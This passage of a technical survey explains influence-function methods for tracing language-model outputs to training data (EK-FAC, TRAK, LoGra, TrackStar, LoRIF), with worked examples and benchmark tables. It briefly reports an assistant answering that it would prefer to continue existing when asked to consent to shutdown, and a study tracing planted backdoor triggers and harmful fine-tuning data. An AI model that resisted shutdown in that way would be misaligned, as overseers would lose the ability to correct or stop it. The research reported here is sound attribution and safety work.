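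Ilyas and Engstrom claim near-exact predictions of how a model's outputs depend on its training data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) shows that this accuracy can disappear over a long training run. For a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. After the researchers limited the size of the intermediate results, the LDS was between 0.17 and 0.22, which they describe as near chance. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over short stretches of 100 steps, starting from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters. A simpler method, which multiplied the gradients at a single checkpoint, scored close to zero.

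Downward curvature can cause this kind of overflow. With a curvature of −0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a shift by 1.05. The shift is about 130 times as large after 100 steps and would be about 10²¹² times as large after 10,000, far beyond the range of the number formats common in training. In a real network the shift would soon reach a region where the loss curves differently, but a derivative taken along the original path does not reflect that change.

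*MathaMAGICal* also reports that scores that match the results of retraining for one training run can fail to match them for runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. This limits their use for predicting how the data would affect a developer's next model, since that model will start from different random parameters.

### Replacing the Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by looking at many parameter settings near the trained ones. They define a probability distribution over the parameters θ, proportional to

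exp(−[sum of all training losses] − (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²),

which favours settings that fit the data and lie close to θₛ. The influence of a training example is the rate at which the average test loss over this distribution changes as the example's weight increases. A standard identity from statistical physics shows that this rate equals

−covariance of L(z, θ) and L(z_test, θ).

A training example is helpful if its loss and the test loss tend to rise and fall together across the sampled settings. For example, if the training losses at three settings are 1, 2 and 3 and the test losses are 2, 3 and 7, the sample covariance is 2.5. The influence is then −2.5, so giving the example more weight should lower the test loss.

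If the training loss is quadratic with Hessian H and the two losses are nearly linear over the sampled region, the covariance reduces to the ordinary influence function, ∇L(z_test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), apart from a factor for the number of examples. The constant γ acts as damping. When the losses are not linear, the covariance also reflects how they curve over the sampled region, which a single gradient and Hessian cannot capture.

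Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by starting from θₛ and taking noisy gradient steps while pulling the parameters back towards θₛ. At each sample, they compute the loss on every training example and test point of interest. The method therefore works with any network that has gradients, but its accuracy depends on how well the samples cover the distribution, which is hard to ensure for a large network.

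They measured the LDS by retraining an image network with about 2 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. The covariance method scored about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse Hessian. It did slightly better with small data sets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, with larger ones. Both methods beat TRAK, which uses compressed gradients. EK-FAC was about five times as fast on this network. It also scored better on a language model with 14 million parameters, where sampling was harder.

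For larger language models, the comparison of computing time reverses. Kreer and colleagues calculated the influence of 400 text sequences on 18 test items in models of increasing size. For the largest models, their method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC, which has to analyse the whole network before it can score anything. EK-FAC does this analysis only once, so its disadvantage would shrink in a study with more test items. Kreer and colleagues judged that retraining at this scale would take too much computation, so they compared speed and memory but not accuracy.

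### Retraining a language model without its most influential sentences

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker claim than the LDS does, that the sentences with the highest scores matter more than others, by retraining networks with 67 million parameters from scratch. Their paper, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, examines how language models learn rules of grammar from sentences that do not directly illustrate them. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to rank about 2.4 million training sentences, set aside those that contained the phenomenon, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

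In all five models and for every phenomenon, removing these sentences lowered accuracy on held-out test items more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test items lowered accuracy less than removing these. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

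These results are hard to reconcile with the view that influence scores in deep networks are mostly noise. Dai and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores through the PBRF, not as predictions of retraining. Their test could succeed even if the predicted sizes of the effects were badly wrong and the ranking of individual sentences was only roughly right. They also gave each retrained model the same initial parameters and data order as the original, which removes much of the usual variation between training runs. Testing the influential sentences alone took 75 complete training runs, one for each combination of phenomenon and model, and the comparison groups required many more.

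## Approximating the Hessian of a language model

LiSSA, the recursive estimate that Koh and Liang took from Agarwal and colleagues, never stores the Hessian, but it is very slow on a large network. An accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Every new test point requires another run. Conjugate gradients would require a pass through the whole training set, perhaps billions of documents, at every step.

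Memory is also a problem, because every vector in the calculation has as many entries as the model has parameters. At 4 bytes per number, one such vector takes up 208 GB for a model with 52 billion parameters. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues explained in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) that these vectors often leave room in memory for only one training example per step, which makes the estimate less accurate and the recursion less stable. A smaller scaling factor can keep the recursion from diverging, but the recursion then needs more steps.

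### Keeping the steepest directions

Schioppa and colleagues replaced the repeated runs with one analysis of the Hessian. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Their method uses Arnoldi iteration, a procedure from 1951, to find the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

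The procedure multiplies a random vector by the Hessian again and again. With curvatures of 10 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) and then (100, 1), so it turns towards the steeper direction. Arnoldi iteration also makes each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so that they don't all converge on the same direction. After 200 multiplications, the Hessian's action on these vectors fits in a 200 × 200 matrix, whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. The method keeps the largest of them, often only 10 or 100. If eₖ is the kth eigenvector and λₖ its eigenvalue, the influence becomes, apart from its sign, the sum over the directions kept of

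(eₖ · ∇L(z_test)) × (eₖ · ∇L(z)) / λₖ.

Each example is thus reduced to 10 or 100 numbers, which software can compute without ever storing the example's full gradient.

Keeping the steepest directions seems odd because, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, they count least in the inverse Hessian. The inverse multiplies a gradient's component by 0.1 where the curvature is 10, but by 100 where it is 0.01. Schioppa and colleagues tried keeping the flattest directions instead and got worse results. One of their explanations is that noise does more damage in flat directions. If sampling error raises both curvatures by 0.005, the multiplier for the steep direction changes by 0.05 per cent, but the one for the flat direction falls from 100 to 67.

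On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, scoring the training images with ten steps of LiSSA took 4,900 seconds. Arnoldi took 353 seconds to analyse the Hessian and then less than 2 seconds to score the images using 100 directions. The largest network Schioppa and colleagues analysed was an image transformer with 300 million parameters. Finding the top 200 eigenvalues of its Hessian took 15 hours on a four-core TPU, Google's processor for neural networks.

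Schioppa and colleagues used each example's influence on its own loss to look for bad data, as Koh and Liang had done with spam. They did not compare their scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The gain from using curvature varied by task. A random projection of the gradients, which ignores the Hessian, was slightly better than Arnoldi at finding mislabeled digits, and TracIn was better than both. Arnoldi did better in translation. From 100 million German–English sentence pairs collected from the web, Schioppa and colleagues kept the 10% with the lowest Arnoldi scores and trained a new model on them. The model scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.6 for pairs selected with the random projection and 17.8 for training on all the pairs.

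### Two small matrices for each layer

Another approximation, Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), uses the structure of a network's layers to keep some information about every direction. James Martens and Roger Grosse published it in 2015, two years before Koh and Liang's paper, as a way to train networks faster. Researchers did not apply it to the influence functions of language models until 2023.

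K-FAC starts from the Gauss–Newton approximation and sets every entry that links weights in different layers to zero, which leaves one square block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 TB.

The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. If aⱼ is the value of that input and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for the weight is gᵢaⱼ. The block's entry for the weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is the average over the data of

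gᵢ aⱼ gₖ aₗ.

K-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the output derivatives, so this average splits into two:

(average of aⱼaₗ) × (average of gᵢgₖ).

The first averages form a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix A, and the second form a matrix S of the same size. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, which replaces each entry of A with that entry times S. Only A and S need to be stored, and together they have 2 million entries and fit in 8 MB.

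For each input, one computes the output derivatives using a label drawn at random from the model's own predictions. With the usual loss for language models, averaging over such labels gives the Gauss–Newton matrix, whereas using the real training labels generally gives a different matrix.

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. To multiply a gradient by the inverse of the block, one arranges its million entries as a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix V and computes

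S⁻¹ V A⁻¹.

Inverting the two factors takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for the full block, and is needed only once per model. Each test point then requires two matrix multiplications per layer.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

The independence assumption can be wrong even for a layer with one weight. Suppose half the examples have a = 2 and g = 1, and the other half have a = 1 and g = 2. The true average of a²g² is 4. The averages of a² and g² are both 2.5, and K-FAC multiplies them to get a curvature of 6.25. Dividing by 6.25 instead of 4 makes every influence 36 per cent too small.

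In 2018, Thomas George and colleagues proposed eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which fixes this error. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives a million directions for the layer described above. K-FAC sets the curvature in each direction to the product of the two eigenvalues, so 2,000 numbers determine a million curvatures. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures each curvature from the data, as the average squared component of the gradient along that direction. In the example with one weight, this gives the correct value of 4. Damping is also easy to include because it adds the same constant to every curvature.

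For a layer with a million weights, the correction requires storing the million curvatures and both sets of eigenvectors, a total of 3 million numbers. EK-FAC still assumes that each layer's true eigenvectors have the Kronecker form, and it omits any curvature linking one of its directions to another, as well as all interactions between layers. Hassibi and Stork found in 1993 that the off-diagonal entries of a Hessian mattered a great deal for pruning, although their networks were tiny and the diagonal approximation they criticised was much cruder than EK-FAC.

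### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae, Cem Anil and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model's answers come from copying passages of its training text or from something more general. The answers alone can't show which, because either could produce the same sentence.

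K-FAC was originally designed for layers that process one input at a time, but a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. A sequence of 512 tokens would contribute 512 times the curvature of a single token if the tokens' gradients were unrelated, but 512², or about 262,000, times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues computed the eigenvectors as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvatures using the full summed gradients. They covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

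With the inverse Hessian so much quicker to apply, most of the remaining work was computing the training examples' gradients. Computing them for the whole corpus would take as much computation as training the model, cost millions of dollars, and have to be repeated for each new question. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. First, they used TF-IDF, a standard text-search method, to select the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and its answer. This is quick, but it can miss text that is related in meaning but uses different words. Second, they took unfiltered training sequences, computed each gradient once, and compared it with the gradients of dozens of questions, which they stored in compressed form. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million sequences this way, still only a fraction of the corpus.

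"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) checks the accuracy of EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because retraining the models wasn't feasible. On small image and regression networks, and on an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and took far less time to compute when there were several queries. Both methods correlated with the PBRF better than a plain dot product of gradients did. These results show that EK-FAC is a good substitute for LiSSA, but not how well its scores predict the effect of retraining. The paper's 52-billion-parameter model is also 64 times as large as the largest model in the comparison.

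### Abstraction and word order

The clearest finding was that the most influential sequences differed with model size. In one example, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with this exchange but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was a report on Israeli coalition politics that contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

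Grosse and colleagues saw the same change in other examples. For a word problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's influential text was a legal dispute over the clips that secure a lift, while the largest model's included worked arithmetic. They also translated two of the questions into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences that most influenced the original questions had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

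Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare; a score of 0.1 means that one more copy of a sequence would make the answer about 10 per cent more likely. When the researchers asked for famous quotations, the top sequences contained the exact passages, so the method could detect direct copying. Apart from such quotations, they found no clear case of copying in the assistant's answers.

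The examples need to be read with some caution, partly because the selection flatters the method. Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and said they did not know whether such sequences were errors or genuine influences. In some cases they printed the second, third or fourth most influential sequence because it was more interesting. The questions about the assistant also came from a larger model that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on narrower data, while the influences describe smaller models before fine-tuning. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later adapted EK-FAC to models trained in several stages.

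The finding on word order came from a more controlled test. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote possible training sentences about it. They then measured each sentence's influence on the model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with that name. Paraphrases had a strong influence if the name came last and a much weaker one if it came first. When the name came first, deleting the rest of the sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

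Grosse and colleagues report the same pattern in translation, where swapping the order of the languages in influential English–Mandarin passages lowered their influence at least tenfold. In the passage they print, however, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, and the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. They suggest that a transformer represents preceding words in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so what it learns in one set of layers does not carry over to the other.

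Influence functions describe only small changes around the trained parameters, so this result could have been an artefact of the method. Later in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues confirmed the weakness it pointed to without using influence functions. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts stated in one order and found that the models could not answer questions that required the reverse order.

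### Procedural knowledge and reasoning

Laura Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to study reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They scored training documents totaling 2.5 billion tokens for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and compared the scores for factual questions with those for simple math problems.

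For questions of fact, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. The most influential documents usually contained neither the final answers nor the answers to intermediate steps. Many instead showed how to carry out the procedure, for example with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned methods from these documents and were not simply retrieving answers.

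The comparison between questions is more convincing evidence for this than a list of striking examples would be, because random errors in the scores would not produce the same ranking of documents for different problems of one type. But a systematic error could, since a document with an unusually large gradient, for example, may score highly for many questions. The contrast with factual questions makes such an error less likely to explain the whole result, but does not rule it out.

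### The case against influence functions for language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued that such successes probably reflect the choice of cases. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small data sets in which they thought they knew which examples should matter. To reduce the computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

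One task was to find the source of a fine-tuned model's harmful answers after 20 harmful examples had been mixed with harmless ones in its training data. Another was to check whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class as the test example, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic. In the last task, trigger phrases were planted in the training data, and the goal was to find the examples containing the trigger that had set off a response.

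They compared LiSSA, a faster formula called DataInf, the plain dot product of gradients, and RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example was of the expected kind for Llama 2.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
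| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical changes, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Li and colleagues blamed errors in the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They thought the most fundamental problem was the definition of influence, since a change in a model's parameters need not change what it does. RepSim is the practical choice for anyone who needs to remove harmful examples from a fine-tuning set, because it worked in nearly every case and required little compute.

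The results are weaker evidence about influence functions in general. LiSSA and the dot product give almost the same figures in every row, so the Hessian hardly affected LiSSA's rankings. This could happen if the scaling factor was very small, because each step of LiSSA would then add little more than another copy of the test gradient, and the result would rank the examples just as the dot product does. The tests did not include EK-FAC, which had matched the PBRF better than the dot product did in Grosse and colleagues' experiments.

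The tests also assume that the most influential example must be one of the same kind. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless data raised the rate at which Llama 2 complied with harmful requests from 0.24 per cent to over 90 per cent, while fine-tuning on harmless data alone raised it only to 0.48 per cent. But removing one of 20 similar examples may change little, as with the two copies of (10, 5) in the regression example. Li and colleagues did not test this by removing examples one at a time. RepSim has an advantage in such a test because it measures similarity, which they also used to define the right answer.

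These objections do not fully explain the second row. The dot product found a harmful example 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random would find one 8 per cent of the time. A result so far below chance suggests that the dot product systematically favours certain harmless examples, perhaps those with large gradients.

### Combining EK-FAC with an iterative solver

The error in the inverse Hessian is the easiest of Li and colleagues' three causes to reduce. EK-FAC is fast, but its error is fixed, while LiSSA can approach the exact answer if one waits long enough. ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, describe it as using EK-FAC as a preconditioner for LiSSA's type of recursion, which reduces the number of steps. A preconditioner is a rough inverse that rescales each correction. If B is the rough inverse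 and v the test gradient, a step of this kind is

new estimate = old estimate + B (v − H × old estimate).

Suppose the true curvatures in two directions are 10 and 0.1. Plain LiSSA must scale the loss down to suit the steeper direction. With a factor of 0.1, each step removes only 1 per cent of the remaining error in the flat direction. Suppose also that EK-FAC overestimates both curvatures by a quarter, as 12.5 and 0.125. Used alone, it gives an answer that is 20 per cent too small. Used as a preconditioner, it removes 80 per cent of the remaining error in both directions at every step, leaving about 0.03 per cent after five steps. LiSSA would need about 800 steps to get as close in the flat direction.

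The method still needs Hessian-vector products for each test point, so it is slower than EK-FAC. It also reduces only the solver error, which accounted for a small share of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining in Bae and colleagues' tests.

### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Software has made these methods available to people outside the large AI companies. Kronfluence, a PyTorch package by Juhan Bae, computes influence functions with K-FAC or EK-FAC. Dai and colleagues, linguists and computer scientists at Yale, used it in their 2026 study of grammar. Retraining without the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen ones.

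Their question required a different quantity from the usual test loss. They had pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and the same sentence with "sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. A pass or fail has no useful derivative, so Dai and colleagues used

ln(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. This is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the correct sentence, and grows steadily as its preference shifts to the other. They averaged it over several hundred pairs for each grammatical phenomenon.

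They also corrected for gradient size, the possible source of error in the harmful-data test. If q is the gradient of this average, g a training sentence's gradient and B the EK-FAC inverse, their score is

qᵀBg / √(gᵀBg).

For example, let B be the identity matrix and q = (1, 1). A sentence with gradient (6, −2) has an ordinary influence of 4, and one with gradient (1, 1) has an influence of 2. After the correction, the scores are 0.63 and 1.41, so the second sentence ranks first because its gradient points in the same direction as q.

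A median of only 5.7 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each phenomenon directly illustrated it, and the highest share for any phenomenon was 34.1 per cent. The rest, which Dai and colleagues call indirect evidence, often shared part of the relevant structure. For example, one phenomenon concerns the choice between "themselves" and "itself" when a relative clause separates the word from its subject. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no relative clause, but was among the most influential for this phenomenon in all five models. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, indirect evidence met the structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. The indirect evidence for related phenomena overlapped by an average of 11.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for unrelated ones.

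Shared vocabulary explained little of this, which is surprising because a model 12 times as large seemed to depend on matching words in the Anthropic study. The difference may owe as much to what the two studies measured as to the models. Grosse and colleagues looked at the top few sequences for a single answer, where one rare word can dominate the gradient. Dai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs and looked at tens of thousands of training sentences, so the effects of particular words would tend to cancel out.

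After retraining, the largest drops in accuracy were mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned. In those cases, removing the influential sentences may have disturbed a fragile preference for certain sentence patterns rather than knowledge of a grammatical rule. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for these checks, and the validation took about 5,700 hours of GPU time, which was feasible only because the models were so small.

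## Storing and searching the gradients of a training corpus

With EK-FAC, applying the inverse Hessian takes fairly little compute, but ranking a whole corpus still requires comparing each question's gradient with that of every training example. It would be better to compute the training gradients once and store them than to recompute them for each new batch of questions.

A single gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters, however, takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per number. The table compares this with a gradient compressed to 65,536 numbers. The last row is the size of C4, a collection of web text that developers use to train language models.

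| Training examples | Full gradients | Compressed gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 131 kB |
| 1 million | 16 petabytes | 131 GB |
| 365 million | 5.8 exabytes | 48 TB |

### Random projection

The usual way to compress a gradient g with p entries is to multiply it by a random matrix P with k rows and p columns. The entries of P are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each of the k numbers in Pg is then a random weighted sum of all the entries of g. For any two gradients g and h,

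average of (Pg) · (Ph) = g · h.

To see why, take one row r of P. The product (r · g)(r · h) is a sum of terms rᵢrⱼgᵢhⱼ, where rᵢrⱼ averages 1/k when i = j and zero otherwise. On average, each row therefore contributes (g · h)/k, and the k rows together contribute g · h.

If two gradients have length 1 and their true inner product is c, the error in the inner product estimated from k stored numbers per gradient has a standard deviation of √((1 + c²)/k). This does not depend on p, the number of entries in the original gradient, so a gradient with billions of entries needs no more stored numbers than one with millions. With k = 65,536, the estimate of an inner product of 0.1 is nearly always between 0.09 and 0.11. Searching a large corpus is harder, because dozens of passages among 365 million unrelated ones would score above 0.02 by chance.

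Projection also shrinks the Hessian to k × k. The Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian is an average of outer products of training gradients, so the damped influence depends on the gradients only through their inner products. The projected gradients are therefore enough to approximate the influence.

### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses projection to reduce a neural network to a logistic regression. It defines the network's output as f = ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability the network gives the correct class. The usual loss, −ln q, then equals ln(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. Near the trained parameters, f is roughly linear in them, so its gradient can serve as the explanatory variables.

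After projecting these gradients, Park and colleagues applied Pregibon's one-step formula from 1981. They found that the weights in the matrix and the division by one minus the leverage had little effect, and dropped both. The score of training example i for a test example is then

φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − qᵢ),

where φ and φᵢ are the two projected gradients and Φ is the table of all the training ones. The last factor gives little influence to examples that the model already predicts with confidence. As in linear regression, ignoring the leverage is usually safe when examples far outnumber dimensions, here the k projected ones.

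TRAK averages its results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few examples.

To measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. They compared TRAK with datamodels, a method that fits the scores directly to the results of tens of thousands of training runs or more. On an image classifier and a language classifier, TRAK could match the accuracy of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times as fast. TRAK still needs several trained models, and the developer of a large language model usually has only one, but saved checkpoints from a single run can be used instead.

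### LoGra

For a large model, the projection matrix itself can take too much memory. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers requires a 128 TB matrix. When they tried TRAK on models with more than a billion parameters, it ran out of memory on a GPU with 80 GB.

The LoGra method projects gradients within each layer, using the same structure as K-FAC. For one token, a layer's gradient consists of every product of an input value and an output derivative. LoGra multiplies the inputs by one small random matrix and the output derivatives by another, then multiplies every number in one of the resulting short lists by every number in the other. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, reducing each side to 64 numbers gives a projected gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers.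 The two matrices together have 128,000 entries, compared with 4.1 billion for an ordinary projection. LoGra never has to form the full gradient, and for the 8-billion-parameter model the matrices fit in about 1 GB.

This shortcut increases the error for some pairs of examples. Suppose two tokens produce the same inputs to a layer but orthogonal output derivatives, all of length 1, so the true inner product of their gradients is zero. Only the 64 numbers from the output side distinguish the two tokens, so the error has a standard deviation of about 1/√64, or 0.125, compared with about 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers.

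Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 and a billion tokens of web text. LoGra processed 4,696 tokens a second on one A100 GPU, or the whole set in about 59 hours, and the projected gradients took up 3.5 TB. It could then compare 79,000 pairs of questions and training sequences a second, while EK-FAC compared 12 because it had to recompute the training gradients for each batch of questions. For 256 questions, they estimated that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours. At LoGra's measured rate, the same comparisons would take less than two GPU-hours.

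The researchers tested accuracy on three small networks that they could retrain up to 1,800 times. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, representation similarity and, on the two image tasks, TRAK. For the large models, they checked only whether the top-ranked passages resembled the model's answer. The passages generally did for Llama 3, but often did not for the weaker Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers also had to correct the scores for gradient size, because otherwise passages with unusually large gradients ranked first. They stopped at a billion tokens because they ran out of disk space.

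### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a model's entire pretraining corpus. The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained for two passes over the English part of C4, which contains 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, uses the same layer-by-layer projection as LoGra and keeps 65,536 numbers per passage. The index takes 87 TB, about twice the figure in the table above, which suggests 4 bytes per number.

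Chang and colleagues do not report how long this took. At the speed LoGra reached on a model of the same size, computing the gradients for 160 billion tokens would take about 9,500 GPU-hours. That would cost about $38,000 at the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote for an A100.

TrackStar corrects gradients in three ways before comparing them. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, which the training software had already recorded. It gives less weight to the components that are common to all the questions, about 1,000 of the 65,536, because passages that match only the form of a question would otherwise rank too high. It then rescales every gradient to length 1 so that long passages with large gradients do not dominate the results.

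Rescaling matters more in a large search than in a small one. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK 300 distracting sentences per question, as earlier studies had done, it usually ranked a correct sentence near the top. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, was 0.401. With 19.6 million candidate sentences, it fell to 0.001. They attributed the drop mainly to TRAK's lack of rescaling and its use of one average probability for a whole passage. A method that works on a small set of candidates may therefore be useless for searching a whole corpus.

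### Influence compared with text search

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two search methods that do not use the language model. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Gecko compares numerical summaries of meaning. The test used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

For each fact, the researchers used a separate model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the language model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

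| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradients, not rescaled | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradients, rescaled | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for TrackStar's choices.

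One reason for the difference is that a model learns little from a sentence it can already predict. If it gives the next word probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that word's score is p − 1. At p = 0.1 this is −0.9, but at p = 0.99 it is only −0.01. A passage stating a familiar fact may therefore have almost no influence on the finished model, even if the model originally learned the fact from it. Text search is unaffected because it compares only the words.

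Another reason is that passages can support an answer without stating it. The correct answer to the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died is Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu who writes about Ethiopia, and the next mentioned Addis Ababa and a singer called Alemayehu. The model's answer was probably a guess based on the name. The top passage for a question about a Dutch poet's native language mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were errors, such as a podcast announcement retrieved for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

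The test of influence somewhat favours TrackStar, because it measures the effect of a single training step. TracIn approximates that effect with a dot product of gradients, and TrackStar computes something close to this. The test shows what would happen if the model saw the passage again, but not whether it would have known the answer without ever seeing the passage. Text search is still the better place to start when looking for the source of a fact. Influence is more useful for finding out why a model gives an answer that no single passage explains, although the two kinds of search agreed more closely as models grew and trained for longer.

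### LoRIF

Storing more numbers per gradient makes the estimates more accurate, but the gradients then take longer to read from disk. When Li and colleagues timed LoGra on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, reading the stored gradients took 96 per cent of the 211 seconds needed to answer a batch of questions.

Their method, LoRIF, released in January 2026, compresses the projected gradients again. LoGra stores a small table for each layer, for example 64 × 64. LoRIF can approximate this table by multiplying a column of 64 numbers by a row of 64, so it stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. It also keeps only the steepest directions of the projected Hessian. In the timing test, the two changes cut the time from 211 seconds to 7.

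A single row and column approximate the table only roughly, capturing 30 to 39 per cent of the gradients' total squared size in GPT-2 small and a model with 7 billion parameters. LoRIF compensates by using the space it saves to store a much finer projection. The table below gives its most accurate settings for each model. For GPT-2 small, those settings used 32 rows and columns per layer.

| Model and training examples | Method | Accuracy | Storage (GiB) | Time to answer the questions |
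|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | LoGra | 0.31 | 575 | 211 s |
| GPT-2 small, 233,000 | LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 | 287 s |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters, 2.2 million | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 | 782 s |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters, 2.2 million | LoRIF | 0.99% | 647 | 470 s |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 | 1,088 s |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million | LoRIF | 0.39% | 1,335 | 844 s |

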